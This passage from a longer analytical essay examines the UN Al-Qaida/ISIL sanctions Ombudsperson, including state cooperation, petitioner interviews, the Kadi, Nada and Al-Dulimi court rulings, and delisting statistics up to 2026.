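Some governments answer a request for information by saying only that they oppose removal. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, asked objecting states to give their reasons so that he could assess their objections. He has to consider states' opinions seriously, but an objection without reasons adds no information, so it should count for little, even from a powerful government.

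He was clearer about states that send no information. He wrote that a petitioner should not suffer merely because governments failed to reply, and that the lack of information can be taken to mean that none exists to justify keeping the name on the list.

Since 2011, an Ombudsperson who has seen nothing persuasive can recommend removing the petitioner from the sanctions list, and reverse consensus makes that recommendation hard to overturn. This gives governments a reason to cooperate and gives the office some of a court's leverage, although it cannot order disclosure.

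A security service may share no evidence because it has none, or because sharing it would endanger an informant who is still in place. The Ombudsperson cannot always tell which, and under this approach may recommend delisting someone who really does finance attacks. The service's government can then try to persuade the other members of the Committee to keep the person listed, but it would probably have to tell them at least some of what it had refused to tell the Ombudsperson. A permanent member could avoid this disclosure by taking the case to the Council and using its veto.

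The Ombudsperson's task is harder when a state makes a specific claim but will not show how it knows. A state might say that a man sent money to an ISIL cell in 2016 but refuse to say whether it learned this from a bank, an intercepted call or one of his rivals. Malanjum asks for supporting documents "wherever possible", but he does not explain in any of his 2024 and 2025 reports how much weight he gives a claim without them. He expects a state defending a listing to explain at least why the narrative summary still holds, so a name could stay on the List because of a good explanation with no document behind it.

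Designating states made the accusations, so they should be the best source, but Malanjum complained in March 2024 that some had taken a "hands-off" approach and often sent very little. They may have little to send on the oldest listings, because officials who inherit a file like the one-page memo on Al Barakaat cannot add much to it twenty years later. In another case, the petitioner's name had appeared in a Security Council resolution, so the listing had no designating state to defend it.

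Malanjum also asks governments for any information that helps the petitioner, but he has no way to find out if they withhold it.

### How many states reply

Malanjum's reports to the Council count the replies he received in three periods of about six months each.

| | September 2023 to March 2024 | March to September 2024 | September 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests he sent | 37, in six cases | 5, in three cases | 5, in two cases |
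| Submissions containing information | 21 | 17 | 5 |
| States that gave a view on removal | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| States that said they had no information | 8 | 4 | Not reported |
| States that never replied in completed cases | 5, in one case | 7, in two cases | 1, in three cases |

In the middle period, the 17 submissions outnumber the five requests because most answered earlier requests and some states wrote more than once. The rows therefore cannot give a response rate, but the share of states that did not answer can be roughly estimated. Of the 37 requests in the first period, 29 concerned the four petitions Malanjum had just accepted, or about seven per petition. If he asked a similar number of states in each of the two cases completed by September 2024, about half of them did not answer.

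The last column looks much better, with one silent state in three cases, but six cases are too few to establish a trend. The figures also do not measure the quality of submissions, which might be anything from a paragraph to a court file. The reports do not name the silent states, which may have had nothing to say or may have decided not to help.

The Monitoring Team also supplies information, but Malanjum found that its quantity and quality varied from case to case. In September 2024 he called the information it had given him in the four pending cases "not extensive". His office makes up some of the shortfall by searching public sources and consulting outside experts. It has also built a search tool to help trace the growing number of connections between new and old cases.

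### The interview in the petitioner's country

The Ombudsperson does much of the checking in the country where the petitioner lives. Malanjum usually met the authorities in the capital first, then the petitioner. He explained in March 2025 that some governments cannot pass on substantive information electronically or through their missions in New York, and that others will discuss sensitive security matters only face to face. So the Ombudsperson can gather new evidence on a trip as well as test what the office already has.

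Meeting the petitioner matters because the Ombudsperson focuses on the present. Someone who once belonged to Al-Qaida or ISIL may claim to have left, and documents seldom prove such a change of mind. In a 2017 report, which Malanjum cites, the office called an in-person interview "in principle the best way" to assess this. It considered interviews especially important for people who had been detained for a long time, because there may be no recent information about their activities.

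An interview also lets the Ombudsperson use secret evidence without revealing it. A petitioner who answers many questions about old friends and bank transfers does not know which questions come from a classified file, so he cannot easily shape his answers to fit it. He becomes more believable on other points if he volunteers an awkward contact that the file also mentions, and if he denies the contact, the Ombudsperson can ask about it in a different way.

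Interviews can mislead, because an honest petitioner can forget where he was fifteen years ago and a practised liar can seem credible. In the reports from 2024 and 2025, Malanjum gave no figures comparing recommendations made with and without an interview, so his belief that interviews are critical rests on experience. The office said in March 2025 that it had analysed the data collected since it opened, for use in later research, which might allow such a comparison.

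Sometimes the Ombudsperson cannot meet the petitioner. In one case, Malanjum could not contact the petitioner directly for security reasons, so he interviewed a relative and a lawyer who had filed the petition on the petitioner's behalf. Lack of money can also prevent an interview, as it temporarily did in one case between September 2024 and March 2025. The office also relies on interpreters, who hear everything the petitioner says. In 2024 it budgeted for UN staff interpreters for the first time, because they know its work and their contracts require confidentiality.

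### What the petitioner learns, and when

The Focal Point told petitioners little beyond the outcome. The Ombudsperson gives them information during the dialogue and after the decision. The information given during the dialogue matters more for their defence, and states have the most control over it.

Malanjum wrote in March 2024 that basic fairness requires petitioners to know "the core of the information" behind their listing and to be able to respond to it. But he must also respect the conditions that states attach to their material. He could not do both if a state showed him the core of its case and forbade him to pass on any of it. If he ignored the material, sanctions might be lifted from a dangerous person. If he relied on it, the petitioner would lose because of an accusation he had never heard. Malanjum does not say in his reports which he would do, or whether this has happened.

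Petitioners have gradually learned more after the decision on their petition. At first they received the Committee's reasons, and later rules added a summary of the Ombudsperson's analysis. They have also received redacted reports since 2021, when the Ombudsperson's office and the Committee agreed on the practice. The Council made this compulsory in June 2024, after Malanjum asked it to write the practice into the rules.

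The 2024 change therefore made little difference to what petitioners received. But it made the arrangement more secure, because the Committee's membership changes every year and later members could have quietly dropped an informal practice.

The redacted copy comes too late to help in the case it describes. It mainly helps a refused petitioner prepare another request, because it may show what kind of evidence would be more persuasive.

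Since June 2024, the Ombudsperson has had to send each report, as soon as it reaches the Committee, to the designating state, the petitioner's states of nationality and residence, and every state that supplied substantive information. In the previous resolution, one paragraph required the Ombudsperson to share the report with participating states, but the next allowed its release only on request and with the Committee's approval. Malanjum followed the older, stricter practice until the Council resolved the contradiction.

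Representatives of the participating states can now attend when the Ombudsperson presents his report and give the Committee their governments' views on the case, although they do not stay for the deliberations. Malanjum said that this had improved the discussions and helped maintain trust in the process, since states could see how he had used their information. The change has also widened the gap between the two sides, because an accusing government can read the report and comment on it before the decision, while the petitioner has to wait until afterwards.

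When a petitioner applies again, the permanent members can look up the earlier report on him, but elected members and the other states involved may not be able to. In September 2024 Malanjum asked the Committee to let him send those states the earlier reports and attach them to the new one.

### Can an informed outsider answer for the petitioner?

A petitioner cannot rebut an allegation he has not heard. The Ombudsperson's office answers that an independent person who has read the file can test the allegation for him. The Al Barakaat case includes two kinds of allegation that can be used to check this claim.

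Jumale was falsely alleged to have been in Afghanistan with bin Laden. An Ombudsperson who had the designation package could have asked him where he lived in the 1980s and requested his passport, without mentioning Afghanistan or the source. He would have disproved the claim without knowing that anyone had made it. An outside reviewer can test an allegation this way whenever it concerns a fact that records or witnesses can confirm.

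The informants who linked the company to bin Laden may have been trying to discredit a rival. Jumale knew who his competitors were and who bore him a grudge, but an Ombudsperson who read the informants' names in a file might not have recognised any of them. She could have asked him who wanted to harm him and compared his answer with the names, but this could have worked only if he guessed correctly and the state gave her the names.

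The Ombudsperson also sees only what the state chooses to include. An Ombudsperson reading the Al Barakaat file would have had no reason to suspect that about half of the relevant American intelligence was missing. Some courts that hear secret evidence appoint a lawyer to contest it for the absent party. The Ombudsperson has no such lawyer, and has to both challenge the evidence and decide how much weight it deserves.

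The office's approach therefore works best against false claims about places, dates and payments, and less well against a malicious source or an incomplete file. It is a large improvement on the Committee's early practice, when most members had not seen the evidence. But it does not meet Malanjum's own standard, which is that the petitioner himself should know the core of the case and be able to respond.

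### The dispute over publishing the reports

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. They can study the Ombudsperson's methods in the office's regular reports to the Council, which are public, and in its *Historical Guide of the Ombudsperson Process*, which collects the analytical sections of those reports. But the comprehensive reports, in which the Ombudsperson applies these methods, remain "strictly confidential", as Malanjum put it in March 2025.

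Scholars cannot find out whether successive Ombudspersons have demanded the same amount of evidence, how often a state's silence has led to a removal, or whether anyone has stayed on the List because of intelligence they were never told about. Outsiders also cannot confirm Malanjum's statement that the redactions cover only security concerns. A petitioner can see that a passage is missing, but not why. The Committee and the states that supplied information can check how Malanjum used it, but the process is supposed to test the conduct of these same governments.

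Malanjum wanted to publish redacted reports after a removal, and a government outside the Committee made a similar suggestion in September 2024. He argued that when the Committee removes a name, it accepts that there is no longer a reasonable and credible basis for listing the person, who therefore no longer threatens international peace. Publication would show the public and other governments why he had recommended the removal.

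Some of the material is private, including details about the petitioner and people who spoke to the office. When he raised the proposal with the Committee's chair on 1 October, he also said that greater openness must not discourage states and others from sharing information in future cases.

Publishing the redacted report that the petitioner already receives could lead states to share less information, but the risk may be smaller than it looks. A state that fears exposing an informant has to worry first about what the petitioner will see, and publication would tell him nothing new. The informant's other enemies could read the report, though, and might recognise details that meant nothing to the petitioner. Governments may also object because publication could embarrass them. A report on a successful petition explains why the evidence for a listing was not good enough, and the designating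 state would rather not have newspapers quote it.

The proposal would also show the public only the cases in which the evidence failed, so it still could not judge whether the Ombudsperson was too lenient or too strict. Publishing anonymous extracts from refusals would help, but a few biographical details might be enough to identify someone on a public list.

Malanjum hoped to continue the talks with the next chair, but the Council had still not appointed one when he announced his resignation in March 2025. Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, noted in August 2026 that members had yet to agree on that year's committee chairs.

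## 2010–2016: Courts judge whether the Ombudsperson is enough

In 2008 the Court of Justice had left open whether European judges might defer to the UN if its procedure improved. Kadi's second lawsuit let them answer that question, because Kimberly Prost became the first Ombudsperson while the case was pending.

Germany's Constitutional Court had already made this kind of bargain. In 1974 it decided to check European legislation against German basic rights for as long as (*solange*) the European Community offered no equivalent protection. In 1986 it found that the Community now did, and stopped checking, but kept the power to start again. Tzanakopoulos (2013), in *Falling Short*, found the same reasoning in the lawsuits over the List. If he is right, the Security Council could have ended the litigation by creating a good enough procedure, and the dispute was about how good that procedure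 had to be.

### The first answers, in 2010

The UK Supreme Court considered the office in *Ahmed* in January 2010, six weeks after resolution 1904 created it and before anyone had been appointed. The judges heard argument that the resolution had substantially changed the position of listed people. Lord Hope welcomed the improvements but said there was still not "any effective judicial remedy". Lord Mance objected that listed people had no guarantee of learning enough about the case against them to answer it, or even of learning which state had accused them. He would have accepted a national or international tribunal, but he did not regard the Committee as one. Lord Rodger conceded that the Committee's procedures might be the best available if it was to fight terrorism effectively, but wrote that mistakes would still happen and that the people affected had no realistic prospect of correcting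 them.

On 30 September 2010, eleven weeks after Prost started work, the EU's lower court, by then renamed the General Court, annulled the regulation that had kept Kadi's assets frozen since 2008. The judges did so with some reluctance. Their predecessors had refused in 2005 to review the List, and they now acknowledged that criticisms of the higher court's 2008 judgment "are not entirely without foundation" (quoted in Council of the European Union, *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II*, 2010). But they thought that only the higher court could reconsider its own ruling, and they then applied it "with a vengeance", as Cuyvers put it in *The Kadi II Judgment of the General Court*.

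The judges held that even with the Ombudsperson, listed people lacked effective judicial review, for at least these reasons. She could investigate a listing, but no independent body could hear a challenge to it and decide the facts and the law. The Committee still removed names only by consensus. The designating state still decided how much evidence the listed person saw, and could keep its own identity from him.

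Nine months later the Council reversed the consensus rule for cases in which the Ombudsperson recommends removal. The ruling may have encouraged the change, though the like-minded states had been pressing for a stronger office anyway.

The judges also decided that, while the UN offered no such review, they would look beyond the Committee's summary to the evidence behind it and ask whether that evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent. The authorities would have to produce the evidence even if it was secret. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi’s funds* (2010), the Commission had observed Kadi's rights "only in the most formal and superficial sense", since it took no proper account of his reply. The judges also wondered whether a freeze that had lasted nearly ten years was still a temporary precaution.

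The Commission, the Council of the European Union and Britain appealed in December 2010. Kadi's money stayed frozen despite his win, because an annulment of this kind takes effect only when the appeal fails.

### Nada: a travel ban in an enclave

While the appeal was pending, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decided the case of Youssef Nada, the banker whose treatment had prompted Dick Marty's motion in the Swiss Senate. The travel ban had confined Nada to Campione, an Italian exclave of about 1.6 square kilometres, from which he could not reach the rest of Italy without crossing Switzerland.

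Nada asked the Swiss authorities to take his name off their national list, which copied the Committee's. They did not examine his complaint that the measures violated his rights. On 12 September 2012 the Strasbourg court found that this breached Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority. The Committee had taken Nada off its own list three years earlier, but the court held that he could still complain because Switzerland had neither acknowledged the breaches nor made amends for them.

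The Swiss government cited the Ombudsperson as proof that the system had improved. The judges described the new procedure in their summary of the law but did not assess it, because the Committee had removed Nada from the list three months before the Council created the office. They noted that Switzerland's Federal Court had conceded that the UN offered no effective remedy.

Tzanakopoulos thought that *Nada* threatened the sanctions more than any earlier ruling. The Convention then bound 47 states, almost a quarter of the UN's membership, and the judges seemed to expect all of them to review listings that the Charter obliged them to enforce. He recalled that the last comparable refusal came in 1998, when the Organization of African Unity decided to stop applying sanctions against Libya and the Council soon suspended them. The comparison is a little strained, because the African governments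 had agreed to defy the Council, whereas a European government could satisfy the judges by examining each complaint and might still keep most of the freezes.

### Kadi leaves the List

On 5 October 2012 the Committee removed Kadi from its list after considering his request and the Ombudsperson's report (Bot, 2013, *Opinion of Advocate General Bot*). The EU then removed him from its own list. The report is confidential, so the public does not know what Prost concluded about the allegations.

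Kadi first sued in December 2001, but his court victories in 2008 and 2010 did not free his money. The EU unfroze it only after he had applied to the Ombudsperson and the Committee had removed him from the List. On this evidence, the office gave him the practical remedy that the courts had not. But according to Bot, the Ombudsperson acknowledged that the 2008 judgment had led to the creation of her post.

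The Court of Justice heard the appeal anyway, eleven days after the Committee's decision. The EU institutions and Britain wanted to know what they would have to prove in later cases, and Kadi wanted a ruling that the EU had acted unlawfully. The judgment could no longer affect his status, as the international law blog Opinio Juris (2013) noted.

### What the EU has to show

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 18 July 2013. Thirteen member states had supported the Commission, the Council and Britain. They included Denmark and Austria, which had pushed for fairer procedures in New York and now argued that those procedures justified lighter review by judges. Ireland and the Council asked the Court to abandon its 2008 position altogether. The Court declined, and its judgment, *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), set out what the EU must do before and after someone sues.

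Before it decides to keep a name on its list, the EU must send the person the Committee's summary of reasons, let him reply, and examine his reply carefully and impartially. If the reply raises real doubts, the EU may need to ask the Committee, and through it the state that proposed the name, for more information. The Commission had sent Kadi the summary and invited his comments, so the judges found no fault with those steps.

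If the person sues, the judges ask whether each reason is substantiated and is detailed and specific enough for him to answer. At least one reason must pass both tests and be serious enough to support the freeze by itself. The judges said one is enough because the freeze is preventive. A man who disproves four allegations out of five can therefore still have all his assets frozen. A criminal court would acquit on each unproven charge and sentence only for the rest.

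The EU bears the burden of proof, so a listed person does not have to prove, for instance, that he never financed Al-Qaida. The EU does not have to produce everything behind the summary, but what it produces must support the reasons it relies on. If it has nothing to produce, the judges base their decision on the summary, the person's answer and the EU's response to it, and they disregard any reason that this material does not establish.

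On this point the Court of Justice was easier on the EU than the General Court, which had treated the failure to disclose the evidence as a breach of Kadi's rights in itself. The Court of Justice called this an error, because the Commission had only ever had the summary and could not disclose evidence it did not have. But an authority that holds no evidence will usually lose if the listed person answers in detail, so the correction made little practical difference to someone in Kadi's position.

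### Evidence the applicant may not see

In 2008 the Court told judges to find "techniques" for handling secret evidence but named none. The 2013 ruling gave them a procedure, mostly adapted from *ZZ*, a judgment from six weeks earlier.

A state might accuse a charity director of paying a bomb-maker, give the EU an intelligence report about the payment, and ask that the director not see it. The EU cannot cite secrecy to withhold the report from the judges. They read it and decide for themselves whether security, or relations with another country, requires keeping it from the director.

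If the judges think the director could safely see all or part of the report, they invite the EU to show it to him. If the EU refuses, they ignore whatever he has not seen. If they accept that the report must stay secret, they look for a compromise, such as a summary telling him that he is accused of paying a particular man in a particular year. They then consider how much he could have said if he had seen the whole report, and whether his inability to comment makes the report less convincing.

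That last step addresses how far to rely on an accusation the petitioner never heard, a question the Ombudsperson's published methods leave open. The judges can give such an accusation less weight, or set it aside when the secrecy is unjustified.

The Ombudsperson nevertheless has better access to the evidence than the EU does. States can send intelligence straight to her office, and by 2013 several had signed arrangements to do so. The EU has to ask the Committee, which may not have the file and need not send it. In Kadi's own case, nobody had given the EU any secret evidence, so the rules on such evidence could not be used.

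### The five allegations

The Committee had listed Kadi in October 2001 at the request of the United States, five days after the US Treasury designated him. Its summary of reasons, written seven years later, made five allegations. The General Court had dismissed them together as too vague to answer, but the Court of Justice examined them one at a time and found only the last too vague.

| Allegation | Kadi's answer | What the Court decided |
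|---|---|---|
| He founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which operated under a forerunner of Al-Qaida and joined Al-Qaida in 2001 | It was a charity, mainly for famine relief, and had closed by 1998 at the latest | Specific, but the EU produced no evidence of the link |
| In 1992 he hired Shafiq Al-Ayadi, who was working with bin Laden, to run its European offices on the recommendation of an Al-Qaida financier | The offices helped refugees from Bosnia and Croatia, and he had no reason then to suspect either man | Specific, and perhaps enough for the first listing, but too old to justify a freeze in 2008 |
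| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man and had supported no fighters | Specific, but nothing allowed the judges to check the statement |
| Planning sessions for an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia may have taken place at a Sarajevo bank of which he was a major shareholder | The bank was a commercial investment, auditors had found no sign of terrorist funding, and the Saudi authorities had never questioned him about it | Specific, but the EU produced no evidence of any such sessions |
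| His companies in Albania passed money to extremists, and bin Laden provided capital for four or five of them | He denied it and called the summary vague | Too vague, since it did not identify the companies, the extremists or the dates |

The allegation about the bank shows how little detail the Court of Justice required. The General Court had objected to the words "may have" because a possibility is hard to rebut. The Court of Justice replied that a listing may rest on suspicion, as long as someone can later test whether the suspicion is justified. The allegation still failed, because nobody had given the judges any means of testing it.

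The judges treated the appointment of Al-Ayadi differently. Kadi admitted it, so it needed no proof. He argued that the West had seen bin Laden as an ally against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and that the Committee listed Al-Ayadi and the man who recommended him only in 2001 and 2002. The judges thought the appointment might conceivably have justified the first freeze, but by 2008 it was sixteen years old and could not justify another without more recent evidence. The Ombudsperson similarly asks whether a listing has a basis today.

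The Court rejected every allegation and dismissed the appeals. Its decision does not show that the allegations were false, because the judges saw none of the American evidence. A US federal court had found the Treasury's evidence against Kadi sufficient, although his lawyers told the Court of Justice that the American case rested on wholly different grounds. The European judges protected Kadi from sanctions that nobody would justify to them, and they would have done the same for a guilty man whose accusers refused to share their evidence.

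### What the judges made of the UN's improvements

The appellants and their allies called the Ombudsperson "a decisive new departure" because listed people could argue their case before someone independent, and since 2011 the Committee had needed a consensus to overrule her when she recommended removal. Kadi's lawyers replied that she could not compel states or the Committee to do anything, that her recommendations did not bind the Committee, and that any member could refer a case to the Security Council, where the permanent members had a veto. They also quoted the office's first report, from January 2011, where Prost herself had pointed out that she lacked access to classified information.

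Yves Bot, the Advocate General in the case, largely agreed with the governments. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives an independent, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. In March 2013 Bot advised the judges to keep their power to review EU listings but to use it sparingly. He said they should check strictly whether the EU had given the listed person adequate reasons and properly considered his answer. They should intervene over the truth of those reasons only if there was a manifest error.

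Bot argued for restraint because the freeze was preventive, the UN Charter gave the Security Council the main responsibility for peace, and choosing whom to list involved political judgments about where the threat lay. He also relied on the wording of the 2008 judgment, which required "in principle the full review" of EU measures. The General Court had emphasised "full", but Bot took "in principle" to allow exceptions and thought terrorism was the obvious case for one.

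The Ombudsperson was central to his argument. She required a "reasonable and credible" basis for every listing she examined, he wrote, so the Committee's procedure was no longer "purely diplomatic and intergovernmental". He thought European judges could presume that the Committee's decisions were justified unless new evidence showed otherwise. He warned that states might stop giving the Committee confidential material if they expected European courts to demand it. He also thought it would be paradoxical for the Court to ignore improvements that its own ruling had prompted.

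The weak point in this argument is that the Ombudsperson examines only the listings of people who apply to her. The Committee adds names without her, and many listed people never petition. Her review might support Bot's presumption when she has examined a case and advised the Committee to keep the name, but it is little evidence that a listing she has never seen is reliable. The regulation Kadi challenged dated from 2008, before her office existed.

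The Court rejected Bot's approach to the evidence and dealt with the UN's reforms in two paragraphs. It said that, despite the improvements, the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The only authority it cited for this was the passage in *Nada* that endorsed the Swiss Federal Court's view of the UN remedies. The Swiss court formed that view before the Council created the Ombudsperson, so the citation cannot show that the new office was inadequate.

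The judges' other, better reason was that effective protection must allow the person to obtain a court's declaration that his listing was unlawful, which means the listing "is deemed never to have existed". Such a declaration may restore his reputation and make up for some of the harm. The Ombudsperson cannot make one, because the office reviews only whether a listing is justified now, so Kadi left the List without any finding about his eleven years on it.

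To meet this standard, the Council would have had to let someone declare its committee's listings void from the beginning, which the permanent members had resisted in 2009. More access to intelligence or a stronger voting rule would not have been enough.

### Al-Dulimi and other later rulings

The Strasbourg court returned to UN sanctions in 2016, in a case about a list that the Ombudsperson does not cover. In 2003 the Security Council had ordered states to freeze the assets of senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. In April 2004 a separate sanctions committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the Council described as the former head of finance of the Iraqi secret services, and Montana Management, a Panamanian company that he managed.

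Al-Dulimi asked to be taken off the list, with the Swiss government's support, and the committee's chair invited him to send documents. He replied in January 2005 that he wanted to give evidence in person. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) records that nothing came of this request and that by September he had asked the Swiss authorities to proceed with the confiscation. In November 2006, before the Focal Point existed, they ordered the transfer of almost 270 million Swiss francs, nearly all of it the company's. Switzerland's Federal Court checked that he and the company were on the list and owned the money, and dismissed their appeals.

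On 21 June 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing in the Al-Dulimi case. The Swiss Government accepted that the judgment was final (*Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case*, 2016). The majority found that the Swiss courts had not provided meaningful review (Human Rights Law Centre, *ECHR finding that UN sanctions in Switzerland incompatible with international human rights*). The court said the Swiss authorities should have made sure that the listings were not arbitrary before enforcing them (European Sanctions, *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing*, 2016). It dismissed the claims for damages.

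The requirement to avoid arbitrariness seems lighter than the Court of Justice's requirement that the EU substantiate at least one reason. It applies to national authorities, so a state could meet it without any change at the UN. Neither judgment settles whether the Strasbourg court would accept the Ombudsperson's review as equivalent to its own standards, because Nada left the List before the Ombudsperson existed and Al-Dulimi was never eligible to apply to her.

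EU judges continued to hear cases about the Al-Qaida List. On 21 March 2014 the General Court ruled on a claim by Hani El Sayyed Yussef, one of the men in the *Ahmed* case, over the Commission's refusal to take him off the EU's list. On 14 January 2015 it ruled on a claim by Abdulbasit Abdulrahim, who had left the Al-Qaida List while his case was pending. According to JHA's *New EU General Court sanctions decision* (2015), the General Court had first seen no need to decide the case after his removal, and he appealed. In the 2013 Kadi judgment, the Court of Justice relied on its ruling in that appeal to explain why a person may still need a declaration after delisting. Leaving the Al-Qaida List through the Ombudsperson therefore does not prevent a person from going to an EU court.

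### A substitute, a complement or a way to avoid a court

Tzanakopoulos argued in 2013 that the office, as it stood, could not replace a court. For it to do so, someone independent would have to decide challenges rather than advise on them, and removal would have to stop depending on the Committee's consensus. He credited the Council with reversing the consensus rule, but doubted that this was enough while a permanent member could still take a case to the Council and veto removal. He considered disclosure the most serious gap, since resolution 1989 only "strongly urges" states to share what they know.

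He thought, though, that courts might accept less than all this, and that for confidential material it might be enough to oblige states to show it to the Ombudsperson. In a commentary on Kadi's case, the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, similarly objected that a petitioner does not get full access to the evidence and that a political body still makes the decision.

Bot's opinion comes closest to treating the office as a complement to the courts. He would have had the Ombudsperson examine the evidence, while European judges made sure that the EU gave reasons and considered the listed person's reply. Kadi's experience supports a slightly different division of labour. Prost could receive intelligence that the judges never saw, and her review ended with his removal from the list. The judges, unlike Prost, could rule that the EU had acted unlawfully.

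Some of the governments' conduct supports the more suspicious view that they used the office to avoid a court. The Council created it while lawsuits were threatening the List, and fourteen EU states later cited its procedures as a reason for judges to examine the evidence less closely. If the judges had agreed, governments would have faced non-binding recommendations instead of binding rulings. But petitioning the Ombudsperson does not prevent anyone from suing, and Kadi did both.

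How adequate the office seems also depends on where the listed person lives. Someone whose assets are in the EU can ask the Ombudsperson to review the listing and also ask a judge to annul the freeze. In a country whose courts hold that they cannot review Security Council decisions, he has only the Ombudsperson. Whether states answer her questions then matters more to him than how far she falls short of a court.

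## 2010–2026: What changed in delisting, acceptance and compliance

The Ombudsperson's office regularly reports how often petitions succeed. Delisting is the only one of the office's three supposed effects that can be counted. Its effect on acceptance, meaning how far governments and courts regard the List as legitimate, has to be inferred from what governments have done and said. The claim that a fairer procedure also made states enforce the sanctions better is only an assertion.

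### Grants and refusals

By 28 March 2025 the Committee had decided 105 petitions after a full review, granting 72 and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The grants took 67 people and 28 companies or other entities off the List. Petitions are a better measure than names because 23 of the 28 entities came from the single case of Ahmed Nur Ali Jumale, the founder of Al Barakaat.

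| Total up to | Granted | Refused | Share granted | Petitions since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 29 | 2 | 94% | 49 |
| July 2016 | 50 | 12 | 81% | 70 |
| February 2018 | 57 | 17 | 77% | 80 |
| December 2021 | 65 | 23 | 74% | 99 |
| March 2024 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 111 |
| September 2024 | 71 | 31 | 70% | 111 |
| March 2025 | 72 | 33 | 69% | 112 |

The figure of 29 for July 2013 is calculated from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2013), which gives 34 completed cases. It excludes two refusals, one withdrawn petition and two people whom the Committee removed by a separate decision while their cases were open. One of those two was Osama bin Laden, whom American forces had killed about two years earlier.

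Petitioners' success rate has fallen over time, which the overall totals do not show. They won 29 of the first 31 decisions and 21 of the next 31. They then won 7 of the 12 decisions up to February 2018, 8 of the 14 up to December 2021, and 7 of the 17 up to March 2025. From February 2018 to March 2025, refusals outnumbered grants by 16 to 15.

The next known decision evened the count. On 9 June 2025 the Committee removed another name after a petition, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). It is unclear whether later removals belong in the count. The Committee removed seven names on 21 May 2026, but that announcement, unlike the one in June 2025, did not attribute the removals to a petition. It removed three more on 24 October 2026, and the UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October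 26, 2026* (2026) does not give the reason.

### Why refusals caught up

The most likely explanation is that the weakest listings were challenged first. The early List included people like the Al Barakaat managers, who had every reason to petition as soon as they could because the designating state had little or no evidence against them personally. The people who remained were on average harder to clear, which would produce a gradual decline. The decline also continued through the terms of four Ombudspersons, so one unusually strict official cannot explain it, although each might have been slightly stricter than the last.

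Later listings were probably also better founded, because since December 2006 the Council has asked designating states for a detailed statement of case. Since 2015 the sanctions have also formally covered ISIL. The Ombudsperson asks whether a person's link to a group exists today, and someone who joined ISIL in 2014 has had less time to break with it than someone who dealt with Al-Qaida in the 1990s. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because the office never names the people whose petitions fail, so nobody can look up when the Committee listed them.

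Repeat requests have an uncertain effect on the figures. A refused petitioner cannot appeal but can apply again with relevant new information. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*, the refusal letter may suggest what to provide, which should help a second attempt, though the petitioner has already lost once. The table counts cases rather than people, so someone refused in 2015 and removed in 2019 would appear in both columns. The Office had accepted two repeat requests among the eight new cases it reported in January 2017. Richard Malanjum, the fourth Ombudsperson, later noted an increase in repeat requests but gave no number.

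Changes in state cooperation cannot easily explain the refusals, because cooperation got worse. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, reported in 2013 that only one request to a state had gone unanswered in six cases, and that every designating state had replied. In 2016 four requests went unanswered in four cases, according to the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2016). In one of the three cases that the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2021) covered in detail, a designating state did not reply, and some of the replies from other states only repeated the narrative summary. By 2024 seven states had failed to answer in just two cases.

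Malanjum wrote that a state's silence can mean that it has no justification for a listing. Petitioners succeeded less often as cooperation declined, although applying that principle consistently should have led to more removals. Either the remaining cases were strong enough to survive poor cooperation, or he gave states more credit in practice than his reports suggest. The comprehensive reports would show which, but they are confidential.

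### Fewer petitions

Prost received 49 petitions in her first three years. The office accepted only 63 more in the nearly twelve years that followed. In the year to March 2025, Malanjum accepted one new petition and returned a repeat request that contained nothing new.

That year was not the only quiet one. The office had received 78 petitions by January 2017 and 79 by that August (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2017), and only 80 by February 2018. In the six months to March 2024, it accepted four petitions, one of which had arrived before that period. With so few petitions, one quiet year is weak evidence that people had given up on the procedure.

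The *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, September 2024) gives Malanjum's view that one reason might be that listed people did not know about the office. The office is supposed to write to everyone the Committee adds, but it often has no address. In the first half of 2013 the Committee added five entries, none with an address Prost could use. In 2021 the office asked a government for the addresses of newly listed people, and the government replied without them. Malanjum produced a booklet, toured Southeast Asia and recruited lawyers who would work for free.

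Other listed people may know about the office and have good reasons not to apply. Someone who still fights for ISIL could not truthfully sign the statement that he has no association with the group. Others on the list are dead. The names removed in May 2026 included Mustafa Hajji Muhammad Khan, an Al-Qaida courier who had reportedly died in a drone strike in October 2012, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). The Committee had reviewed his entry in 2021 and kept it.

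In March 2024 Malanjum proposed that the Committee refer names to the Ombudsperson without waiting for petitions. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) sets out two options. The Committee would automatically refer each new name within a set period after listing, or refer a name whenever the annual review found that the person's own state did not object to removal, or both. He argued that this would also reduce the harm that sanctions do to listed people's families.

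The idea would have resolved one of the strongest objections to relying on the office, that its review reaches only people who apply. It would also have greatly increased the work of a small staff that already needed every permitted extension in some cases. The Council renewed the office three months later but still required people to apply for themselves.

### Would they have come off anyway?

The Committee finished its review of the List in July 2010, the month Prost started work. Anyone covered by that review who petitioned her that winter had just failed to be delisted through it.

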